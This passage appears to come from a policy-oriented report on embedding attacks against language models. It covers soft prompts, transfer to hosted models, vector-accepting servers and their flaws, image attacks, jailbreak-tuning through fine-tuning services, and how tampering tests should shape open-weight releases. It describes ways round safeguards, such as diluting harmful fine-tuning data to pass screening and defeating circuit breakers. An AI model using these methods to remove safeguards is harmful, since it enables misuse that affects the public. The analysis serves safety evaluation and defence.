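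The table can't show how much the embedding step contributed, because the paper gives no results for the starting text on hosted models. On 36 open-weight models other than Qwen2.5-14B, the starting text succeeded 22 percent of the time on average, and the optimised text 46 percent. If hosted models respond similarly, roughly half of the success in the table comes from optimisation and the rest from jailbreaks that needed no vectors.

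There is reason to doubt even that estimate, because the judges saw only the model's answer, not the request. The search alters the words of the request itself, so rounding can change what the prompt asks for, and an unsafe answer to a different question would still count as a success.

The prompts also transferred suspiciously well. When Wu and colleagues optimised prompts separately for each of the 36 models, the average success rate was 44 percent, slightly lower than for prompts made on Qwen2.5-14B. On the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, prompts optimised for that model succeeded 20 percent of the time, while those made on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 57 percent of the time. An attack fitted to one model normally does worse on others, and Wu and colleagues don't explain why the transferred prompts so often did better. Perhaps the search is mostly finding odd text that confuses models in general.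 A simple check would be to add random tokens to the starting text and send it to the same hosted models.

The researchers also did not run other text attacks on the hosted models, so the results don't show whether an attacker would gain anything by starting from embedding vectors.

### Servers that accept vectors

Some software for serving language models, including the widely used open-source program vLLM, can let users send vectors. According to vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, its server accepts vectors in place of text, or mixed with text in a chat message, but only if the operator turns this on at startup. The documentation includes a warning to do so only for trusted users, because vectors of the wrong shape can crash the program.

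The caution is about software bugs, not jailbreaks. NIST's *CVE-2025-62164 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how some versions of vLLM loaded users' vectors unsafely, which let an attacker crash the server and possibly run their own code on it. GitLab's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) argues that the fix only turned the feature off by default and left the underlying problem in place. An operator who enables the feature because they no longer worry about the bugs would also allow embedding attacks, perhaps without realising it.

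NVIDIA's serving software has the same option. The *Reference Guide* for Dynamo lists it as disabled by default, and *Prompt Embeddings* says that in NIM it works only with vLLM. Operators might want the option because NVIDIA presents it as a way for customers to protect sensitive text by turning it into vectors before it leaves their own systems. This gives little privacy if the vectors are ordinary token embeddings, since anyone with the model's embedding table can look up which token each vector stands for.

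A server that accepts embeddings could defend itself by comparing every incoming vector with the model's embedding table and rejecting any that doesn't match a row, apart from small rounding errors. This would block embedding attacks while letting ordinary requests through. The server would then be no more exposed than one that takes text, though customers could no longer use soft prompts for legitimate purposes. Without such a check, text filters can't screen the requests, so the provider has to rely on screening the answers.

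Suppose a server accepts any vectors but guarantees that nobody has altered the weights. Users can't fine-tune or abliterate the model there, so the only alternatives to embedding attacks are text attacks and, where the server allows it, prefilling. If the server runs an ordinary open-weight model, though, an attacker can download the model and change it, or pay for an altered copy that someone else runs. The embedding attack then saves them at most the effort or money that would take.

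An embedding attack matters more if the attacker needs a particular server. For example, a company might connect its model to customer records, which an altered copy on the attacker's computer couldn't access. The attacker could still use a downloaded copy of the same model to find a soft prompt, then send it to the company's server.

Embedding attacks add risk most clearly when a server of this kind runs a model with circuit breakers. In the tests described earlier, such models withstood most text attacks but no embedding attacks. A stricter judge counted far fewer of the answers as successful attacks, and getting a model to produce harmful text is different from getting it to disclose records. But the gap between text and embedding attacks is large enough that an operator who relies on circuit breakers should not let untrusted users send vectors.

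A proprietary model that accepted vectors as input would also be exposed, even though attackers couldn't compute its gradients. Customers would need a way to turn their text into vectors, and NVIDIA's instructions for NIM require access to the model's embedding layer or a compatible one. Anyone with that access could add random noise to a request's vectors and keep trying, as Dubey and colleagues did. Nobody seems to have tested this on a proprietary model.

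### Images

Many hosted services accept images, which are much closer to vectors than text is. A model that reads images uses an encoder to turn the pixels into vectors, which enter the language model alongside the text vectors. An attacker who has the weights of such a model can use the gradient through the encoder to adjust the pixels, much as Schwinn and colleagues adjust a soft prompt.

Rounding is a much smaller obstacle for images. Each colour value in an ordinary image file is one of 256 levels, so rounding changes it by at most half a level, or about 0.2 percent of the range. An image of a million pixels holds 24 million bits before compression, compared with 352 for the 20 tokens above. The image has to pass through the encoder, so the attacker can't reach every possible vector, but they can make much finer changes than swapping one word for another.

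For a proprietary model, however, the attacker has no access to gradients and has to make the image on an open model. The image then has to work on a different encoder and language model, possibly after the provider has resized or compressed it. Fine control over the pixels doesn't guarantee that it will, so an image that works on an open model is not by itself evidence of a threat to hosted ones. Wu and colleagues tested only text and left models that take images to future work.

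Some servers let users skip the encoder and submit vectors directly. vLLM has a setting that limits the size of vectors submitted for text, images, audio and video. An operator who wants to keep untrusted vectors out therefore has to check all of these inputs.

### Fine-tuning services

A provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change a proprietary model's weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private copy, and the customer uses it through the ordinary text interface. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that three companies offered for fine-tuning.

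| Service | Models tested | Does it screen training data? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Yes |
| Google's Vertex AI | Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | No |
| Amazon's Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Yes |

Hiding 100 harmful examples among many more harmless ones got the training data past the screening. Training on harmful examples with no added phrase gave mixed results. It brought GPT-4o to a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35, but adding a harmless style instruction to each harmful example raised the score to 0.7 or more. The strongest version of the attack added phrases that put the model's tendency to be helpful in conflict with its tendency to refuse. It scored close to the maximum on all the main models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku.

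Screening weakens the attack because it forces the attacker to dilute the harmful data. Google's service had no screening, so the researchers could also train on harmful examples alone. This raised the score by about 50 points out of 100 on Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already almost fully compliant after training on the diluted data. If newer models learn from fewer harmful examples, as these results suggest, screening has to become stricter to give the same protection.

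A job on one of these services cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. The whole attack on GPT-4.1 took less than an hour, including ten minutes of a researcher's time. The attacker then has a cooperative version of a proprietary model and can query it as much as the provider allows. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on a general exam scored about as well after the attack as before.

Text attacks did much worse in the same study. Murphy and colleagues ran several strong ones without fine-tuning, trying each prompt once. None scored above 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on the other models, while the best jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more. JailBound's prompts succeeded on 30 percent of requests for GPT-4.1 and 36 percent for GPT-4o, two models that Murphy and colleagues also attacked. The studies used different requests and scoring, so their figures can't be compared directly, but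 an attacker who can fine-tune a model would have little reason to start with rounded vectors.

The provider controls that access. The results describe services as they were in 2025, and any of these companies could since have tightened its screening, limited who can fine-tune or withdrawn a model from the service. A provider that finds a malicious fine-tuned copy can also delete it, along with the account that made it. Where fine-tuning isn't available, attackers can choose between prompts like JailBound's and other text attacks, and the provider can filter both.

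## Should a release depend on resisting embedding attacks?

A developer has to finish safety testing before it publishes a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a company that hosts a model can tighten its filters at any time. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found an update excessively sycophantic. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

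### Three positions

The strictest rule would bar developers from publishing a model until it withstands embedding attacks. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this, but there is a reasonable argument for it. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. They argue that evaluators should likewise test models under attacks at least as strong as the ones the models will face. Embedding attacks suit this purpose because someone who can feed a model any vectors can do everything a person typing text can do, and much more.

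A second position is that embedding attacks should be one test among several. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for safeguards and evaluations at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before release. Casper and colleagues want a wider range of tests, including pruning (deleting the weights that matter least), compression and merging a model with others. They argue that a safeguard can hold against one kind of tampering and fail against another, so passing a single test may be very weak evidence that a model resists tampering in general.

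The third position is that developers should assume someone will remove the safeguards, and should judge the model by what it can do without them. OpenAI took this approach with gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that developers usually report how often the released version refuses unsafe prompts, although a determined attacker will use an altered one. Their results show that refusal rates can be misleading. On Gryphon Free Response, a biology test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned for misuse scored higher than human experts.

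### Could any useful model pass?

No useful model is known to withstand a well-run embedding attack with no limit on how far the vectors can move. Circuit breakers stopped most automated text attacks but failed on every request under embedding attacks. Hossain and colleagues found that, for each of their 21 models, at least one of nine attacks, usually a form of fine-tuning, raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. A strict resistance requirement would therefore effectively ban open-weight releases. Some people might want such a ban, but they should argue for it openly, because a technical standard that no model can meet obscures the decision to ban releases.

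A regulator could let some models pass by limiting how far the attacker may move the vectors, but real attackers would ignore the limit.

The test could also fail models that are fairly safe to release. Suppose a developer has kept dangerous biology out of the training data so thoroughly that the model has learned none of it. An embedding attack could still make the model comply with a request and write something specific, convincing and false. A judge that doesn't check facts would count this as a successful attack, and the model would fail.

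A model can resist attacks because it is barely usable. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. These methods train a finished model to suppress knowledge of a subject, in this case hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks and six tampering attacks, which change the weights or internal vectors. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gets 25 percent, for the original model and four of the eight methods. The last column gives a conversation rating from 0 to 1.

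| Llama 3 8B with | No attack (%) | Best text attack (%) | Best tampering attack (%) | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |

TAR resisted the attacks best, but Che and colleagues note that the TAR models often struggled to write fluently. A release rule based on resistance alone would still favour TAR over the other three models.

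### Would passing make misuse harder?

If a developer made a model immune to embedding attacks and changed nothing else, attackers would switch to the next easiest attack. The extra effort this takes is the added risk defined at the start, so a rule that requires resistance to embedding attacks can protect the public only by that amount. The amount is close to zero for a popular model with no special defences, because an attacker can download an altered copy instead.

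Even an attacker who has to do all the work might find fine-tuning an easy replacement for an embedding attack. Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes needed to develop each attack. A universal embedding attack took 600 passes in each direction, while they list between 1 and 16 for fine-tuning, though their settings also include a few fine-tuning runs of 25 to 50 steps. Passes can process different amounts of text, so these counts are only a rough guide to the computation required.

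The rule makes more sense for a model that already withstands fine-tuning, refusal ablation and prefilling, because embedding attacks might then be the easiest way to break its safeguards. But this is a reason to require resistance to all four attacks together. Casper and colleagues doubt that even this would achieve much with current methods. They point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a model that withstands them could still be cheap to break. Getting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, though they say it is unclear how big.

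### Could anyone measure it reliably?

If a regulator had set a maximum attack success rate of 10 percent, the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 8B would have passed under its developers' own embedding attack. It would have failed completely once Schwinn and Geisler improved the attack and made more attempts.

Testing more requests doesn't solve this problem. If an attack fails on all of 300 requests, a tester can work out how high its true success rate $p$ could plausibly be:

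$$(1 - p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.01$$

The tester can be fairly confident that this attack would succeed on fewer than 1 percent of similar requests, but a different attack might succeed on all of them.

How much a failed attack should reassure the tester depends on how good the attack is. Let $w$ be the chance, before testing, that the model has a serious weakness, and $d$ the chance that the test would find it. If the test never reports a weakness that isn't there, the chance that the model is weak after a failed attack is

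$$\frac{w(1-d)}{w(1-d) + (1-w)}$$

Nearly every model that researchers have tested was weak, so we suppose that the chance of weakness before testing is $w = 0.9$. If a skilled tester would find an existing weakness 80 percent of the time ($d = 0.8$), a failed attack lowers the chance of weakness from 90 percent to 64 percent. If the tester would find it only 10 percent of the time ($d = 0.1$), the chance falls only to 89 percent, so the test is hardly worth running. These values are invented, but any tester has to estimate $d$, and there is no standard way to do it.

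A successful attack is much more informative. One harmful answer proves that the weakness exists, provided that the judge was right about the answer.

A developer who needs a low harmfulness score to release a product has a reason to stop testing after a few weak attacks. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers may add superficial safeguards to do well on evaluations. A regulator could have an independent tester attack the model with a fixed amount of effort, but researchers haven't settled whether to measure that effort in training steps, tokens, computing or something else. The test's other rules also affect the result. When Hossain and colleagues let an attack lower the model's exam score by 20 percent instead of 10, harmfulness scores rose, especially for two small Qwen3 models.

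### Predicting text jailbreaks

Even if resistance to embedding attacks is a poor condition for release, testing for it can still be useful. If an embedding attack that needs little compute predicted how well a model would resist text attacks that need much more, developers could run it often and run the text attacks only on a few promising versions.

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 33 small open-weight models. Its simulated attacker combined six text attacks and tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, which came to more than 7 million attempts across all the models. A request counted as a success if any of the prompts worked. The paper then checked how well three tests that need little compute predicted the results: an embedding attack, prefilling, and simply making the request once.

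The embedding attack saves a lot of computing time. The simulated attacker needed an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an H100 GPU, or about 144 GPU-hours for the whole set, which is about $290 at the earlier rate of $2 an hour. The embedding attack needed about 5 seconds per request, or 25 minutes and less than a dollar in total. Prefilling and plain requests took about a second per request.

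The abstract reports two correlations, 0.94 and 0.87, and only the 0.87 appears to describe the embedding attack. The 0.94 is for plain requests and is a rank correlation, which measures whether two tests put the models in the same order. The 0.87 is a linear correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line, and plain requests gave a poor linear fit. Squaring 0.87 gives about 0.76, so a straight line based on the embedding attack would account for roughly three-quarters of the variation between models.

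Beyer and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$, which is easier to interpret. Take every pair of models and check whether the cheap test and the simulated attacker agree on which of the two is safer. Ignoring ties, the share of pairs on which they agree is

$$\frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

In the comparison across model families, plain requests had a $\tau$ of 0.83, which means they ordered about 92 percent of pairs correctly. The other two tests, the embedding attack and prefilling, had values of 0.73 and 0.61, or about 87 and 81 percent. The 0.73 is probably the embedding attack's, since Beyer and colleagues conclude that prefilling was generally the worst of the three.

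So the best way to rank these models was to ask them for something harmful and see what happened. This is a little awkward for the case for embedding attacks as a diagnostic. Their advantage shows up when the tester has fewer than about 50 requests. Most of the models answered fewer than 5 percent of plain requests, so a short test can easily miss the difference between a fairly safe model and a very safe one. If a model answers 1 percent of requests harmfully, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 50 requests is

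$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

With 300 requests it falls to about 0.05. An embedding attack succeeds more often, so it can distinguish the models with fewer requests. But asking 300 plain questions takes only about five minutes of GPU time, which is practical for most developers.

Beyer and colleagues also tried the tests on versions of Llama 3 8B after 1 to 300 steps of circuit-breaker training. All three tests roughly tracked the improvement, and plain requests again ranked the versions most accurately. A developer could use any of the three tests to decide when to stop training, without running the simulated attacker on every version.

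These correlations come from small models and only six text attacks. Many of the 33 models were versions of Llama 3 8B, so they provide less evidence than 33 unrelated models would. An embedding attack's result can also be very misleading for a single model. All the automated text attacks that Schwinn and colleagues tried on the circuit-breaker Llama failed, so a developer who relied on the embedding result would have greatly overestimated the danger from those attacks.

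Leo Schwinn introduced embedding attacks as a threat in their own right. *Fast Proxies*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, calls the method "impractical for real-world attacks" because most attackers can only send text. People who download the weights don't have that limit, so the paper doesn't contradict his earlier work, but it does show that the purpose of the attack has shifted towards testing.

### Estimating the worst case

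Che and colleagues asked whether developers could use tampering attacks to anticipate text attacks that nobody has invented yet. They used 65 models, consisting of eight saved versions from each of the eight unlearning methods and a TAR model that its developers had published. For the embedding attack, they changed the vectors of a sentence that introduces the biology questions, and limited how far the vectors could move. They fitted the change to 64 questions and used it on others, so it couldn't simply supply the answers.

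In general, the more knowledge this attack recovered from a model, the more the best text attack recovered too. The same was true for pruning, fine-tuning on harmless text and attacks on the models' internal states. Che and colleagues treated the text attacks as stand-ins for unknown attacks because none of the unlearning methods had used them in training.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, provided a tougher test with a private text attack that most of the researchers could not see. Of the attacks tested, this one best resembled an unforeseen threat. The correlations with it were weaker, including for embedding attacks, and Che and colleagues name only pruning and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly correlated with it.

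They then repeated the study with jailbreaks, using nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. They found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering attacks and ordinary text attacks, which they attributed to having only nine models. Tampering attacks did correlate well with a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. But with so few models, one unusual result can change a correlation a lot.

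Tampering tests seem to add some information to text tests. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict a model's worst result under text attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks, so the predictions explained 59 and 69 percent of the variation. The gain is modest and may not have come from the embedding attack.

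Fine-tuning was much better for a developer who wants a cautious estimate. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, and did as well as the institute's private attack on 60 of them. Fine-tuning seems to have uncovered what the models already knew rather than taught them biology, because a single training step on 64 harmless biology examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and a model can't learn much biology in one step.

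All of these models came from Llama 3 8B, and the larger experiment covered only one subject. Che and colleagues also checked whether the results carried over to another test of dangerous biology, from the UK institute. After they controlled for each model's initial WMDP-Bio score, the results of most tampering attacks were only weakly related to scores on the new test.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

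Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had expert knowledge, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch.

They first removed the refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. An embedding attack would then have had very few refusals left to bypass.

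Next, they trained the model to be good at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it with a web browser and added material from specialists, including laboratory procedures with mistakes that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on competition puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system.

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a model it had already judged to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. On four more tests run by OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological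 risks, the model did about as well as o3 on average.

The comparison with other open-weight models was less clear. Before any malicious training, at least one other open-weight model performed at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. After that training, gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, though often by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them and overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work, and the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

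This is the most convincing of the three approaches because it doesn't depend on whether any safeguard holds or which attack an attacker will choose. But the result is only as reliable as OpenAI's attempt to make the model dangerous, although the company used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. Few smaller developers could match them either, so they would need help to run a comparable test.

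It also works best for harms that require a very capable model. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse material of children. An image model can cause this harm even if it is far below any threshold for biology or hacking. For harms like that, safeguards that stop ordinary users matter a good deal, even if experts can remove them.

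Comparing a model with its rivals also has the problem mentioned at the start, that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### What other developers report

Few developers seem to have followed OpenAI's example. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was, to their knowledge, the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it maliciously before release. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering, although Meta was about to publish both models' weights.

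Several more capable open-weight models have come out since that survey. Amazon (2026) released Ergo on December 1 with results from 12 benchmarks of coding, science and office work. As Amazon says, customers benefit from being able to customise Ergo with their own data, but attackers can fine-tune it too. The benchmarks measure how well the unaltered model does legitimate work, so they can't show what a malicious version could do.

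Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* lists automated benchmarks and expert red teaming among its methods for evaluating severe risks. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, whether by typing prompts, retraining the weights, or anything in between, so readers can't reliably tell from the term alone whether a company has tested for tampering. The developer of an open-weight model should say which attacks its testers tried.

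The verdict on gpt-oss can't be assumed to hold for newer models such as Ergo. OpenAI released gpt-oss partly because even a maliciously fine-tuned version fell short of o3. On Amazon's internal software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4 percent, compared with 55.3 percent for GPT-5.5, a much later OpenAI model than o3. That test doesn't measure hacking or biology skills, but a model this good at software engineering should be tested separately.

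Ergo might fare better in a comparison with rival models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored higher on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's announcement. If the same were true of dangerous abilities, an attacker would gain little from Ergo. But the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro couldn't use that argument, and neither could Mistral if its Large 4 turned out to be the best open model at something dangerous.

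### What official bodies and researchers ask for

Governments mostly ask developers to test realistically and don't require resistance to any particular attack. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to test them with methods at least as good as those of the people likely to misuse them. It gives fine-tuning as one example. According to Casper and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a 2025 publication by the institute includes tampering evaluations among the ways to manage the risks of open-weight models. The voluntary framework that the United States introduced in August 2026 doesn't cover open models.

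Casper and colleagues also want researchers to find out which attacks a tester needs to run, since nobody can try every setting of every attack. Che and colleagues offer a partial answer. They found that three underlying factors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how their 11 attacks did across the 65 models. The most important factor seemed to separate malicious fine-tuning from the other attacks.

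A developer with a limited budget should therefore start with malicious fine-tuning, then add a quite different kind of attack. An embedding attack is a candidate because it takes little compute. It doesn't fully replace text attacks, which had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another but were generally less closely related to tampering attacks. It also doesn't replace refusal ablation, which Che and colleagues didn't include.

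A developer could also widen access in stages, as Casper and colleagues suggest, and watch how people use the model before publishing the weights. A poor result on a tampering test could then lead to a longer trial period, without anyone having to set a pass mark. The developer would still have to decide at some point whether to publish, and watching customers who can't change the weights may not teach it much about attackers who can.

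Whether a developer needs to run an embedding attack depends on why it thinks the release is safe. If it thinks that even a fully altered version couldn't do much harm, the attack is unnecessary, because the developer already assumes in its tests that the refusals are gone. If it expects the safeguards to survive after release, it has to show that they withstand every attack that takes little time or compute. An embedding attack that takes five seconds per request is an easy way to find failures.
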